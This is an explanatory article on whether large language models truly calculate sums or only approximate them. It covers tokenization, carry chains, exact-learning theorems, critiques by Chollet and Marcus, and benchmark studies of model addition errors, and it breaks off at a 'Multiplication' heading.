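# Do large language models understand arithmetic or only approximate it?

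## What is the difference between fitting a curve and calculating?

A large language model, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, is a neural network that developers train to predict the next piece of text. They adjust billions of numbers, called parameters, until the model's predictions fit a vast body of text. Through this training, the model learns to write essays and computer programs and to answer sums, although nobody programs the rules of addition into it. The designers of a pocket calculator, by contrast, build the rule for adding into its circuits, and the rule gives the right answer for any two numbers that fit on the display. Researchers disagree about whether a language model does something comparable or only produces answers that tend to be right.

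### What a model does with a sum

A language model receives 478 as one or more tokens, the units of text it reads and writes, rather than as a quantity. Software called a tokenizer cuts the text into these units, and where it cuts depends on the model. The tokenizer of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, gave tokens to strings of characters that were frequent in its training text, so 710 might have a token of its own while 711 had none, as Singh and Strouse (2024) describe in *Tokenization counts*. Developers have since made the cuts more regular. Qwen models give every digit its own token, according to *Value-Aware Numerical Representations for Transformer Language Models* (2026), while newer versions of Llama and OpenAI's open models have one token for each number of up to three digits. Tokenizers of the second kind split longer numbers into chunks, so GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 receive 8302080 as 830,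 208 and 0.

Nearly all current models are transformers, networks whose layers pass information between the positions in a text. One run through the layers, called a forward pass, gives each token in the vocabulary a probability of coming next. The program around the network picks a token, usually a likely one, adds it to the text and starts another pass. Given "478 + 356 =", a model with one-digit tokens starts from eight tokens and needs three passes to write 8, then 3, then 4. A model with three-digit tokens starts from four tokens and writes 834 in one pass. *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) points out that these are different tasks. The second model has to finish the whole sum within one pass, while the first can leave the 3 and the 4 for later passes.

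Training uses the same passes, run on text whose continuation the developers already have. A formula called the loss measures how little probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. It is usually the negative natural logarithm of that probability, so the loss is 0.69 if the model gave the right token a 50% chance and 0.01 if it gave it 99%. A procedure called gradient descent then calculates whether raising or lowering each parameter would reduce the loss, and adjusts each one slightly in that direction. Developers repeat this over enormous quantities of text.

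The loss applies to one token at a time, which matters a good deal for sums. Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2026) explain why in *When Tokenization is Secretly Output Supervision*. If 834 is a single token, an answer of 835 gets no credit for its two correct digits, and the loss doesn't show which digit was wrong. If each digit is a token, the model gets three separate corrections. A random guesser has a one in a thousand chance of a fully correct answer either way, but it chooses once among a thousand options in the first case and three times among ten in the second.

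This is only the first stage. Developers usually train the model further on example answers, on preferences between answers, and by reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check. Dalton (2026), in *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, follows one model, Olmo-3, through these stages and notes that each includes a significant amount of mathematics. The training text may well contain textbook descriptions of how to add, but nobody programs the method into the model.

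### Long addition and the direction of the carry

The school method for adding 478 and 356 starts with the rightmost column. When a column's total is ten or more, the person adding writes down its last digit and adds a 1, called the carry, to the next column on the left.

| Column | Digits | Carry in | Total | Write | Carry out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Units | 8 + 6 | 0 | 14 | 4 | 1 |
| Tens | 7 + 5 | 1 | 13 | 3 | 1 |
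| Hundreds | 4 + 3 | 1 | 8 | 8 | 0 |

The answer is 834. The same method works for numbers of any length, and Sonoma State University's *Addition and Subtraction*, a teaching text on computer arithmetic, states it as an algorithm for N-digit numbers. In each column, you add the two digits and the incoming carry, write the last digit of the total, and carry 1 if the total is at least ten or 0 if it is not. The largest possible total is 9 + 9 + 1 = 19, so the carry never exceeds 1.

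The school method produces the 4 first and the 8 last, but a language model writing in the usual format has to produce the 8 before any of the digits it depends on in that method. Baeumel and colleagues describe this as a gap between what training rewards and what the task requires, because the loss on the first token measures only how well the model predicts the 8, while getting the 8 right requires a carry from the tens column.

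In this sum the gap is narrow. Since 7 + 5 is 12, the tens column sends a carry to the hundreds whatever the units digits are. *Number Cookbook* (2024) describes the general pattern. A column whose two digits add up to 8 or less never passes on a carry, a column that adds up to 10 or more always does, and a column that adds up to 9 does so only if it receives a carry from the column to its right. The paper's worst case is 44445 + 55556, where four columns in a row add up to 9 and the answer is 100001. Changing the final 6 to a 4 makes the answer 99999, so the first digit of the answer can depend on the last digits of the numbers being added.

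Writing numbers differently can make long chains of carries easier to handle. *Teaching Arithmetic to Small Transformers* (2023) had networks write the answer backwards, units first, so that each new digit depends only on two digits and a carry. Dijkstra (1999), in *Eliminating cascading carries*, showed that the long chains come from ordinary decimal notation. If digits may run from −5 to 6, so that 26 can also be written as a 3 followed by a −4, a carry never travels more than one place, and numbers can be added from left to right by looking only one column ahead. But people write numbers in ordinary decimals, so models have to as well.

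### Fitting

Curve fitting means adjusting the parameters of a flexible continuous function until its outputs match given examples. Polynomials show both the strength and the weakness of the method. Suppose the examples are the first powers of two: the inputs 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4, with the outputs 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16. A polynomial of degree four has five adjustable coefficients, enough to pass through all five points, and the one that does so is

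p(x) = (x⁴ − 2x³ + 11x² + 14x + 24) / 24.

Between 0 and 4, the fitted polynomial stays within 0.03 of 2ˣ. At 5 it gives 31 instead of 32, at 10 it gives 386 instead of 1,024, and at 20 it gives 6,196 instead of 1,048,576. MathWorks' *Fit Polynomial Models*, part of the documentation for a standard engineering package, warns that polynomials of any degree can fit well within the range of the data and "diverge wildly outside that range". Someone who had instead learned the rule "double it each time" could still calculate the correct value at 20.

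Neural networks are also flexible functions with adjustable parameters, and simple ones behave similarly. In *Exactness at Inference*, Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026) trained a network of ten units on the function x² between −1 and 4. The output of such a network is a series of short straight lines, so it matched x² only where those lines crossed the curve, and the error reached 0.27 in between. Adding units shrinks the error but never removes it. Beyond the training range, the last line continues straight, as *How Neural Networks Extrapolate* (2020) showed for networks of this kind, while x² curves away from it.

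A fitted network may still be able to add. According to the same work, these networks extrapolate well when the target is a straight line, and adding two quantities is a straight-line function. Addition is harder for a language model because it gets digits instead of quantities, and as a function of digits, addition has jumps, like the one from 99999 to 100000. A fit can also be exact, as when a polynomial of degree two is put through three exact points of x² and the result is x². "Curve fitting" describes how someone arrived at the parameters, which leaves open what the finished function does.

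### Calculating

The classical account of calculation comes from the logic of the 1930s and centers on the effective method. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Church-Turing Thesis* (1997), such a method is a finite list of exact instructions that always leads to the right result after finitely many steps, as long as nobody makes a mistake in following them. A person with paper and pencil could in principle follow them without insight or ingenuity. Long addition is an example. Calculation here means reaching an answer by a procedure whose steps guarantee the right result for every permitted input. A clerk who follows such a procedure but misreads a 7 as a 1 is still calculating, even though the total is wrong, because the guarantee only covers steps carried out correctly.

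A heuristic, by contrast, is a partial rule that favours an answer without guaranteeing it. For example, someone writing a sum from the left could decide whether a column receives a carry by looking only at the two digits in the column to its right, and assuming a carry if they add up to ten or more. On 478 + 356 this gives 834, which is correct. On 478 + 326 the tens digits add up to 9, so the rule gives no carry into the hundreds, and the result is 704 instead of 804. For the hundreds digit, the rule fails only if the tens digits add up to exactly 9 and the units digits to ten or more, which happens in 1/10 × 45/100, or 4.5%, of cases with random digits. Someone who tested the rule on a few dozen sums might well mistake it for addition.

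Ordinary machine learning, which György, Lattimore and colleagues at Google DeepMind call statistical learning in *Beyond Statistical Learning* (2025), aims for a small average loss over some distribution of inputs. Exact learning, a notion they take from Angluin's 1988 work, aims for a small maximum loss over all possible inputs. If a wrong answer counts as a loss of 1 and a right answer as 0, the heuristic above has an average loss of only 0.045 on the hundreds digit, but its maximum loss is 1, the worst possible. György and colleagues argue that an algorithm is meant for general use, with no particular distribution of inputs in view, so the natural requirement is that it always be correct.

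The maximum is a suitable standard for arithmetic because a sum has only one correct answer. In most of what language models do, a near miss is fine, since a sentence has many acceptable continuations. But 704 is wrong for 804 even though two of its three digits are right. It would do as a rough estimate but not as a bank balance. Small error rates also compound in long answers. If a model gets each digit right 99% of the time, and its errors are independent, it gets a 20-digit answer entirely right 82% of the time and a 100-digit answer 37% of the time.

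### Three questions that are easy to run together

The question of whether a model "can really add" may be about whether its answers are right, whether it calculates them, or whether it understands what it is doing. These questions can have different answers. A printed table of the sums of any two numbers from 0 to 999 is always right, but nobody who looks up a sum in it adds anything. Looking up an entry is arguably a guaranteed procedure for numbers in that range, but it stops working at 1000, which is why tests on numbers longer than any in the training data matter so much. A child who carries correctly but makes a mistake on 8 + 6 has a sound process and a wrong answer. A pocket calculator uses a sound process and gives right answers, but few people would say it understands arithmetic.

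The University of Edinburgh's *Marr's Levels of Analysis* summarises a related distinction that the neuroscientist David Marr drew using the example of a cash register. One can ask what the machine computes (addition), how it does so (for instance, by adding the least significant digits first and carrying), and what physical parts carry out the steps (wires and transistors). Two registers might agree on every total while using different methods, and the totals alone would not reveal the difference. *Language Models, Arithmetic, and Rule-following*, an essay by a philosophy teacher, makes the same point about exams, where teachers ask pupils to show their work because a score is weak evidence of method. A language model's written working is less helpful than it seems, because it is also output and may not reflect how the model reached its answer.

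Sources disagree about whether models calculate. In *Deep Learning with Python*, François Chollet describes a network as a chain of continuous transformations that is ill suited to step-by-step logic and guesses sums by interpolating between examples. György and colleagues think learning systems can become exact if researchers stop optimising for averages. Singh and Strouse take the regular pattern in GPT-3.5's mistakes as a sign of an underlying algorithm rather than fuzzy matching against remembered sums. Dalton, surveying the wider dispute over reasoning and heuristics, finds no consensus and suspects a mixture of both. The essay on rule-following says it is too early to assert that language models cannot learn certain rules. Sources also disagree about understanding. Chollet denies that neural networks understand their tasks in any sense meaningful to people, whereas the essay observes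 that teachers readily credit a pupil with understanding once the pupil shows the right algorithm at work, even with a few mistakes.

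## Why do critics say that fitting examples cannot give reliable calculation?

Before language models existed, people already doubted that a collection of worked sums could replace knowing how to add. In 2007 Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about artificial intelligence and its risks, expressed this doubt in a parable called "Artificial Addition". The people in it add by instinct, much as real people see, without knowing how they do it. Their calculators rely on a table of addition facts that experts typed in for numbers up to a hundred, so asking for two hundred plus two hundred produces an error message.

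In Yudkowsky's story, onlookers suggest ways to make a machine add. Some want more facts in the table. Others want a machine that learns the relations between numbers by watching apples or reading the Web, and still others want to wait for faster hardware. One recommends neural networks because they resemble the brain and people can train them without knowing how they work. Yudkowsky counts all of these proposals as mistakes because each is a way to get a machine to add while nobody understands addition, and none of them succeeds in the story.

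Addition stands for intelligence in the parable, which criticizes AI research as Yudkowsky saw it in 2007, working around its own ignorance. The parable contains no argument about what a neural network can or can't learn from sums. It also did badly as a forecast about AI. *The world where LLMs are possible*, a July 2023 essay by an admirer of the parable, concedes that it "aged not so well", since developers trained networks on text from the Web and got systems that do well at a vast range of tasks. The essay argues that language is a large part of intelligence but no part of arithmetic, so reading the Web is a sensible way to acquire intelligence but a very roundabout way to learn addition. It also remarks that, ironically, the resulting models were still not very good at calculation. The old suspicion about sums therefore persisted in 2023, and several critics had by then made it more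 technical.

### Chollet: a curve is the wrong medium for a program

In Deep Learning with Python, François Chollet describes a language model as a database that interpolates. Training fills it with millions of small text-processing programs, and a prompt retrieves one of them or a blend of several. Because these programs are pieces of a continuous curve, they work near the examples that shaped them and become unreliable further away. Chollet reports that for some months after its release, ChatGPT answered that ten kilos of steel and one kilo of feathers weigh the same, which is the answer to the well-known riddle about one kilo of each.

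Digit addition is Chollet's main example of a program that works poorly as a continuous transformation. A transformer trained on hundreds of thousands of sums like 4357 + 8936 reaches accuracy that is "very high, but not 100%". According to the same chapter, language models without a calculator get about 70% of such sums right, and do better with common digits. Continuous transformations suit image recognition, where a slightly different picture usually shows the same thing, but addition jumps suddenly from one string of digits to another.

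The 70% figure is out of date, and was probably too low for the best models even in 2023. In September of that year, Yang, Ding and colleagues (2023), in *GPT Can Solve Mathematical Problems Without a Calculator*, tested GPT-4 on a standard set of arithmetic problems. It got 98.8% of the four-digit additions and 94.1% of the five-digit ones right. Later models do better still. Chollet argues that this kind of progress comes from companies employing thousands of people to find failures and write better answers, which fixes individual failures but not their cause. That would explain why models stopped failing a famous riddle, but it is less convincing for five-digit addition, where there are ten billion possible sums, too many to fix one by one.

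The claim about continuity is false if it means that a continuous function can't compute an exact carry. Take the total t of one column and write r(z) for the function that returns z when z is positive and 0 otherwise, which is a standard component of neural networks. Then r(t − 9) − r(t − 10) equals 0 for every whole number up to 9 and 1 for every whole number from 10 up. The function slopes between 9 and 10, but no column total falls there. Chollet more carefully says that a suitable network may exist but still not be learnable, because the transformation is too complex or the right data are missing. Assessing that claim requires evidence from training.

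### Marcus and the network that trained on fifty million sums

Yang and colleagues had tried to supply such evidence. They trained MathGLM, a transformer with two billion parameters, from scratch on 50 million arithmetic records. In their abstract, they report "almost 100% accuracy" on multi-digit arithmetic. On a test of 9,592 expressions, many with several operations, MathGLM scored 93.03% and GPT-4 scored 18.84%.

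Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of neural networks, thought the MathGLM experiment was excellent but the paper's title was wrong. In *Math is hard*, Marcus (2023) pointed to a table in which MathGLM's accuracy falls as the numbers get longer, from 85.16% at five digits to 41.05% at twelve. A pocket calculator would score 100% in every row without any training. Marcus concluded that the network was "generalizing by similarity", doing well on problems close to its training data without ever learning an abstract representation of multiplication. He and the psychologist Steven Pinker had made a similar argument about English verbs in the early 1990s. They argued that children learn irregular past tenses by similarity but form regular ones with an abstract rule, and that the neural networks of the time had no way to acquire the rule.

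Marcus misread the table. It covers a mixture of operations, and the figures for multiplication alone are elsewhere in the paper:

| Digits in each number | MathGLM | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 99.9% | 99.4% |
| 3 | 98.3% | 30.3% |
| 4 | 94.9% | 5.3% |
| 5 | 89.9% | 0.0% |

Even with the correction, the results don't support the paper's title, because a calculator that got one in ten five-digit products wrong would be useless. But the GPT-4 results are from 2023. The reasoning models that OpenAI and others began to release in 2024, which write out long working before they answer, multiply five-digit numbers far more reliably.

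It is harder to say whether the decline shows generalisation by similarity. It does follow the training data, in which only 50,000 records, about one in a thousand, had numbers longer than five digits. But a sound method with occasional slips would also become less accurate as numbers got longer. Long multiplication of two five-digit numbers involves 25 products of single digits, and two twelve-digit numbers involve 144. A clerk who got each of these steps right 99.36% of the time would be 85% accurate at five digits and 40% at twelve, almost the same as MathGLM. The match is partly luck, since the test mixed operations, but falling accuracy alone can't show whether a system is generalising by similarity or making occasional slips in a sound method.

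Nearly all of MathGLM's wrong answers were within 1% of the truth. Counting those as correct raises its score from 93.03% to 99.71%. For example, it gave 1889.90 for 14031528 ÷ 7424, where the answer is 1890.02. An approximating network would make errors like this, but a mistake anywhere after the first few digits of a long answer would also leave it within 1%.

A bigger problem with Marcus's conclusion that a language model "never" induces the algorithm is that MathGLM's training records didn't show how to multiply. They broke a chain of operations into single operations, which helped a lot, since the same network trained on final answers alone managed only 40.76%. But each single multiplication appeared as a finished fact, such as 1234 × 7809 = 9636306, with no partial products or carries. The experiment therefore shows what one network learned from seeing answers, but not what a network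 would learn from seeing the method, which was built into Marcus's calculator.

### The exact-learning argument

György and colleagues offer a mathematical reason to expect trouble of this kind, and it applies to any learner, neural or not. They start by writing out the average loss, also called the expected loss, as a formula:

L_μ(θ) = E[ ℓ(Z, θ) ]

Here θ is the model's parameters, Z is an example (a question with its answer) drawn at random from a distribution μ, ℓ is the loss on that example, and E is the average over μ. Developers have only a finite sample from μ, so they can't calculate this average and instead minimise the average over their n examples. For a given model, the two averages usually differ by an amount on the order of 1/√n or less. With enough data, good performance in training therefore carries over to new questions, provided they come from the same distribution.

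The maximum loss, which exact learning tries to make small, is

L*(θ) = sup over x of E[ ℓ((x, Y), θ) | X = x ]

The "sup" picks out the input x on which the model does worst. The remaining average is over the acceptable answers Y to that input, which matters for questions with several good answers but not for sums. György and colleagues note that L* is also the expected loss under the least favourable distribution. Passing even twenty benchmarks does not determine L*.

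They use this to define the statistical shortcut, a phrase that many papers use loosely. A learner has picked up a shortcut when its loss is large compared with the best possible loss. With right-or-wrong scoring, "large" means as bad as guessing at random. This standard is very strict when loss is judged by the worst case, because one wrong sum is enough to make a method a shortcut. Both the one-column carry heuristic and a method that fails on one sum in a trillion count as shortcuts.

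A small example shows how much the two losses can differ. There are a million sums of two numbers from 0 to 999, and the answer has a leading 1 in the thousands place whenever the sum is more than 999. A network might instead learn to write that 1 whenever the sum is 999 *or more*. It would correctly give 1000 for 478 + 522, but it would give 1999 for 478 + 521. Only 1,000 of the million pairs add up to 999, so the network would be right 99.9% of the time. A tester who tried a hundred random sums would have a 90% chance of seeing no error, but someone whose work involved only pairs that add up to 999 would get a wrong answer every time.

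György and colleagues prove a lower bound on the number of examples needed to rule such a mistake out. If two candidate rules disagree on a fraction ε of the inputs, and the learner gets fewer than 1/(2ε) random examples, then for at least one of the two rules the learner has at least a one in four chance of failing to identify it. This is because, with so few examples, it is more likely than not that none of them falls where the rules disagree. The data then look identical under either rule, and whichever one the learner chooses would be wrong if the other had produced them.

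In the example ε is 0.001, so the threshold is only 500 sums, but the fraction of pairs that add up to all nines shrinks tenfold with every extra digit. For twenty-digit numbers the threshold is 5 × 10¹⁹ sums. György and colleagues use binary numbers, asking a learner to decide whether one number is greater than another or greater than *or equal to* it. For two 50-bit numbers, no learner can reliably tell these rules apart with fewer than about 560 trillion random examples. This is equivalent to the addition problem, because a + b exceeds 999 exactly when a exceeds 999 − b. The distribution in their example covers every possible input and gives both answers about equally often, so the usual explanation, a gap in the training data, doesn't apply.

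A second theorem uses symmetry to show that a learner can need the huge sample even if it only has to succeed on one rule, such as addition. Suppose a learner has no built-in preference between the two numbers or between the answers "yes" and "no". Swapping the two numbers and also swapping yes and no turns "greater than or equal" into "greater than". The learner can't favour the first rule over the second, so it needs the huge sample even to learn just the first. Simple networks trained by gradient descent have both symmetries. Transformers have fewer because they keep track of position, but György and colleagues say a similar result holds for them, since no token is marked out as special at the start.

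Training can also make a network lose an exact solution. György and colleagues cite a 2023 experiment by Guy Van den Broeck in which a transformer began with weights that solved a logic problem perfectly, and ordinary next-token training on instances of the problem could destroy that exactness. They also trained a transformer of their own on small logic puzzles, with rules such as "if frail then grumpy", and had it write out each deduction. It scored 1.0 on new puzzles from the same generator and 0.999 on puzzles from a different one. They report the 0.999 as a failure by the standard of exact learning.

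The theorems are sound, but they assume that the examples are random and show only questions and answers, and that the learner has no useful bias toward particular rules. György and colleagues themselves explain that loosening any of these assumptions changes the conclusion. For rules of the "greater than" type on strings of d bits, they prove that there is always a set of at most 2d + 2 well-chosen examples from which a suitable learner gets the rule exactly. In the three-digit case, a teacher would include some sums that make 999 and some that make 1000. The limit on learning from random examples also applies to children, who would be just as stuck if school consisted of random sums with answers. Children get the rule from a teacher, and language models have textbooks and worked solutions in their training text.

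*Differentiable Exact Learning* (2026) uses a theorem by E. Mark Gold to argue that input-output pairs can't identify every computable function, and that rewarding a model only for correct final answers doesn't help unless the model also gets a useful curriculum. Yet the paper reports that a system trained with gradients learned addition and multiplication exactly, so the obstacle lies in what information the examples contain and what the learner tends to infer from them.

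György and colleagues also list objections to their own programme. One is that today's methods may be good enough, since adding more training data could happen to produce a set of examples that teaches the rule. They accept that this is possible but reply that rare mistakes become a safety problem once people let AI systems act on their own. A second objection is that nobody could confirm success. Checking a network on every pair of 50-bit numbers would take 2¹⁰⁰ trials, so a proof of exactness would have to come from analysing how the network works.

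### Could training find the short program anyway?

When the data fit two rules equally well, a learner has to choose between them on some other basis, and preferring the simpler rule would often lead to the right one. "Carry when a column reaches ten" is simpler than "carry when a column reaches ten, but also write a leading 1 when everything adds up to nines" because it covers all columns without an extra clause. In the 1960s the mathematician Ray Solomonoff built a general theory of learning on this idea, in which the shortest programs that reproduce the data get the most weight. No computer can fully implement the theory, because there is no general way to find the shortest program.

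Some researchers who study the insides of networks suspect that gradient descent does something roughly like searching for a short program that fits the examples, a view called deep learning as program synthesis. A table of all sums of numbers up to 999 needs a million entries, while long addition fits into a few lines. If training somehow favours compact solutions, a network with enough examples should replace the table with the method. *Against LLM reductionism*, an essay written partly against Marcus's arguments, cites small transformers that did this on toy versions of addition. One of them first memorised its examples and switched to a general algorithm much later in training.

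The hypothesis explains why such a network would ever abandon a table that already fits its data, which is puzzling on Chollet's picture of interpolation. It doesn't yet predict when this will happen. In the toy experiment the table and the algorithm fitted the training examples about equally well, so the loss alone didn't force the change, and nobody has a full account of what did. Simplicity can also work against the algorithm, because a heuristic that looks one or two columns to the right may be simpler for a network to build than a chain of carries of any length. The heuristic's mistakes also barely raise the training loss. If a model gives the right token a probability of only 1% on one sum in a thousand, this adds about 0.005 to its average loss. Giving the right token a probability of 99% on every sum adds about twice as much.

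In 2020, soon after GPT-3 appeared, a contributor to an online forum predicted how later models would handle addition under two views of scale. On the "weak" view, larger models trained on more data would only interpolate better between rarer examples, so GPT-4 would almost always carry correctly in three-digit sums and start to do well with five digits. On the "strong" view, GPT-5, if not GPT-4, would "actually learn addition". The contributor proposed removing every sum of ten or more digits from the training text and testing whether the model could still add fifteen-digit numbers. The contributor thought the weak view more likely for many kinds of task.

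The weak forecast was very close for GPT-4, which got 99.6% of three-digit additions and 94.1% of five-digit additions right in a test by Yang and colleagues. This doesn't refute the strong view, under which GPT-4 could still fall short. A high score from GPT-5 on fifteen-digit sums wouldn't confirm the strong view either, unless long sums had been removed from the training text, because that view was about performance beyond the training examples.

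### "It only predicts the next word"

Critics often add a cruder argument to these. They say that because language models are trained to predict text, predicting text is all they do, and that predicting what a sum's answer looks like isn't calculating it. *Against LLM reductionism*, for example, quotes Marcus as saying that the systems are "just trying to autocomplete our sentences".

Astral Codex Ten's *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* (February 2026) answers the critics by distinguishing what a process selects for from what the selected thing does. According to a theory popular in neuroscience, the brain learns largely by predicting what it will see and hear next. If so, a child learns to add partly because only adding correctly predicts the teacher's next word after "three plus three is", yet nobody concludes that the child is merely predicting the teacher. Similarly,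 evolution shaped human brains for survival and reproduction, but people doing long division aren't thinking about either.

Philosophers have made the same reply in more general terms. In *LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors*, Grzankowski (2024) accepts that engineers build and train the models for next-token prediction but denies that this fully describes what the models do. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) uses the term "Redescription Fallacy" for denying that a system has some capacity because its operations can also be described in simpler terms, such as statistics or linear algebra. A piano can be described as a collection of hammers striking strings, but it still produces harmony. On this view, the capacity depends on whether the simpler operations are organised so that together they carry out the algorithm in question.

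This refutes the cruder argument but not that of György and colleagues, whose theorems concern which rules a set of examples can single out, whatever happens inside the learner. Chollet's argument also holds in part, because it concerns the finished function and the difficulty of reaching a better one by training. And the fact that neural networks can calculate reliably is not evidence that a particular model does. Someone has to test that model or examine its internals to find out.

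## How well do models add and multiply, and where do they go wrong?

OpenAI tested GPT-3 on 2,000 random arithmetic problems of each type in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced the model. When the prompt contained solved examples, GPT-3 got all the two-digit additions right, 80.2% of the three-digit ones, about 25% of the four-digit ones and about 10% of the five-digit ones. It got 29.2% of two-digit multiplications right. A smaller version, with 13 billion parameters instead of 175 billion, solved only about half of the two-digit additions and subtractions.

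To check whether GPT-3 had memorised the answers, the OpenAI researchers searched its training text for the 2,000 three-digit additions in the test and found only 17. But the search covered only sums written with a plus sign or the word "plus", so it would have missed a receipt that lists two prices and their total. The researchers also noticed that GPT-3 often failed to carry a 1, and inferred that it was "actually attempting to perform the relevant computation". However, a system that had memorised only the sums of single digits, and applied them column by column, would miss every carry. GPT-3 must have been doing more than that, since 45% of two-digit sums need a carry from the units and it got them all right, but there are only 10,000 two-digit sums, so it could have memorised them. Its missed carries in longer sums could have come from a method of carrying that sometimes failed, or from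 having no general method at all.

OpenAI put 50 solved examples in each prompt, and the blogger Nostalgebraist questioned their role. If GPT-3 had learned addition from its training text, it should need only a few examples to recognise the task, and the rest should not help. If it was working out the rules from the examples, it had a general ability to reason about unfamiliar formal systems, which Nostalgebraist thought unlikely in a language model. The examples did help, as GPT-3's accuracy on four-digit additions rose from 4.0% with no examples to 14.0% with one and 25.5% with all 50. But these scores don't show whether it was recognising the task or working out the rules. Nostalgebraist suggested testing whether GPT-3 could also learn from examples of a made-up arithmetic, in which the usual symbols follow different rules.

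### Sums of up to 100 digits

In February 2026, researchers at Google published a much larger test of addition, *AI-rithmetic* (Bie, Dick and colleagues, 2026). They drew 100 random sums at every length from one digit to 100, 10,000 in all, and sent each one to seven systems with the instruction "Write just the answer." Two systems were from OpenAI (GPT-5 and GPT-4o), one was from Anthropic (Claude Opus 4.1), and four were Google's own: Gemini 2.5 Pro with the ability to run code, the same model without it, the lighter Gemini 2.5 Flash, and Gemma 3 27B, a smaller model that anyone can download. The marking was lenient. It ignored commas and counted a reply as correct if any number in it was the right one, even if the model went on to reject that number.

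Six of the seven systems became much less accurate as the numbers got longer, and most of them already made some errors at 20 digits. But models sometimes did better on longer numbers than on slightly shorter ones.

The exception was Gemini 2.5 Pro with code execution, which could write and run programs. It usually wrote a few lines of Python to do the addition, and its accuracy stayed much higher, though not perfect. Python adds whole numbers of any length exactly. The remaining errors occurred when the model didn't use the tool or copied the program's result incorrectly into its reply.

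### Shifted numbers and missed carries

Bie and colleagues then found that two kinds of mistake accounted for most of the wrong answers. In a misalignment error, the model adds the numbers as if one had been shifted left or right. For example, 555555 + 123456 is 679011, but if the first number is shifted one place to the left, the sum becomes 5555550 + 123456 = 5679006. Bie and colleagues counted an answer as misaligned if its first six digits matched those of a shifted sum, for shifts of up to ten places either way. Each problem has 20 shifted sums, and there are about a million possible six-digit openings, so a random answer would match one of the shifted sums about 0.002% of the time.

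In a close carry error, the model carries a 1 from a column that totals 9, or fails to carry from a column that totals 10, counting any incoming carry. For example, the answer 704 for 478 + 326 is missing the carry into the hundreds from the tens column, which totals 7 + 2 + 1 = 10. Bie and colleagues checked the leftmost wrong digit of each answer for this error.

| Model | Developer | Share of errors that were misalignments or close carries |
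|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Google | 92.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | Anthropic | 87.9% |
| GPT-4o | OpenAI | 77.5% |
| GPT-5 | OpenAI | 62.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Google | 60.4% |
| Gemma 3 27B | Google | 55.6% |

Most of Claude Opus 4.1's mistakes were close carries, while Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 mainly misaligned the numbers. More than a third of GPT-5's errors were of neither type. Some models also gave answers at least 50% longer than the correct one, occasionally thousands of digits long.

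The misalignments are good evidence that these models do more than produce something that looks like the right answer. A model that misaligns two numbers is still adding, but it adds the wrong digits to each other. If its answer begins with six correct digits of that misaligned sum, some process must have combined the digits of the two numbers in pairs. The model can't have memorized the answer, because the training text can contain only a tiny fraction of the sums of this length. Such answers aren't near misses either. On sums of 40 to 80 digits, most models' wrong answers fell into two groups. Close carries were common in the group with only a few wrong digits, and misalignments were common in the group with many.

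### How tokens affect the result

GPT-5 was noticeably more accurate when the number of digits was a multiple of three. Its tokenizer splits a number into groups of three digits from the left, so a 21-digit number becomes seven three-digit tokens, while a 20-digit number becomes six three-digit tokens and a leftover token of two digits.

Bie and colleagues found the same three-digit cycle in the misalignments of GPT-4o and Claude Opus 4.1, which also appear to tokenize digits in groups of three. They found no such cycle in the Gemini and Gemma models, which tokenize each digit separately. GPT-4o and Claude Opus 4.1 most often shifted a number by three places, and the Gemini and Gemma models by one, so the most common shift was one token long in both groups. However, the models with single-digit tokens misaligned numbers more often overall, perhaps because they have more tokens to line up.

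These are correlations across different models, but Singh and Strouse had already changed the tokens within individual models while keeping the sums the same. They wrote the numbers with commas, as in 8,302,080, so that the tokenizer of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 split them at the commas instead of grouping the digits from the left. This raised GPT-3.5's accuracy from 75.6% to 97.8%, and GPT-4's from 84.4% to 98.9%. Both models could therefore add these numbers when the numbers' tokens lined up with the answer's, and most of the errors without commas had little to do with the difficulty of the sums.

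Singh and Strouse call these computations "systematic rather than approximate", but heuristics are also systematic because they fail on the same kinds of sum every time.

### Do carries fail at random?

Close carries are common. About 20% of the columns in a random sum have a total of 9 or 10, so a typical 75-digit sum contains 15 of them. Bie and colleagues proposed a simple model of how they go wrong. The language model gets every other column right, and at each close carry it has the same probability p of making a mistake, whatever happened at the others. The probability of a fully correct answer with n close carries is then

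(1 − p)ⁿ

For sums with a typical number of close carries, this gives:

| Length of the numbers | Typical number of close carries | Correct if p = 1% | Correct if p = 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 digits | 2 | 98% | 90% |
| 20 digits | 4 | 96% | 81% |
| 75 digits | 15 | 86% | 46% |
| 100 digits | 20 | 82% | 36% |

To test this, Bie and colleagues took the sums with exactly 15 close carries and chose p for each model to match its overall error rate. They then counted how many close carries the model got right before its first mistake. If the mistakes are independent, these counts should follow a geometric distribution. Gemma 3 27B's counts followed it closely, and most other models' counts followed it roughly. Several models were less likely to fail at the last close carry, near the units.

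A clerk who knows long addition and occasionally slips would make independent mistakes, but a heuristic could produce them too. A close carry arises when a column's total, including any incoming carry, is 9 or 10. A heuristic that uses one neighbouring column to decide whether to carry fails only when a column's two digits add up to 9 and it receives a carry. For random digits, that is about 26% of close carries, so the heuristic would get only about 1% of sums with 15 close carries right. A heuristic that used two columns to the right would fail on about 2.6% of close carries and get about two thirds of the same sums right. This second heuristic is deterministic, but over many random sums its failures would look much like a clerk's occasional slips.

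Neither heuristic can fully explain the errors, because both only miss carries, and the models also carried wrongly when the total was 9. *AI-rithmetic* concludes that language models are "not finding reliable implementations for addition" and rely on error-prone strategies instead. The results show that the models were unreliable, but not whether the strategy is flawed or the network executes it inaccurately. *The Shape of Addition* (2026), for instance, traces carry errors to noise in an internal estimate that the network rounds down to a whole number.

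Testers can learn more by choosing the digits on purpose. Dalton did this with Olmo-3 at three stages of its later training. Some sums needed a carry through every column, and others had digits that suggest carrying without forming a long chain. Depending on the stage, Olmo-3 got 96.8% to 100% of the long chains right but only 65.6% to 73.8% of the sums with misleading digits, even though each carry in a long chain depends on the one before. Misleading digits would cause no particular trouble for a model that added column by column, so the result fits better with a heuristic that responds to how the digits look. The high score on long chains is less impressive than it seems, because sums built to carry in every column resemble one another, and a model may recognise the type.

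### Multiplication

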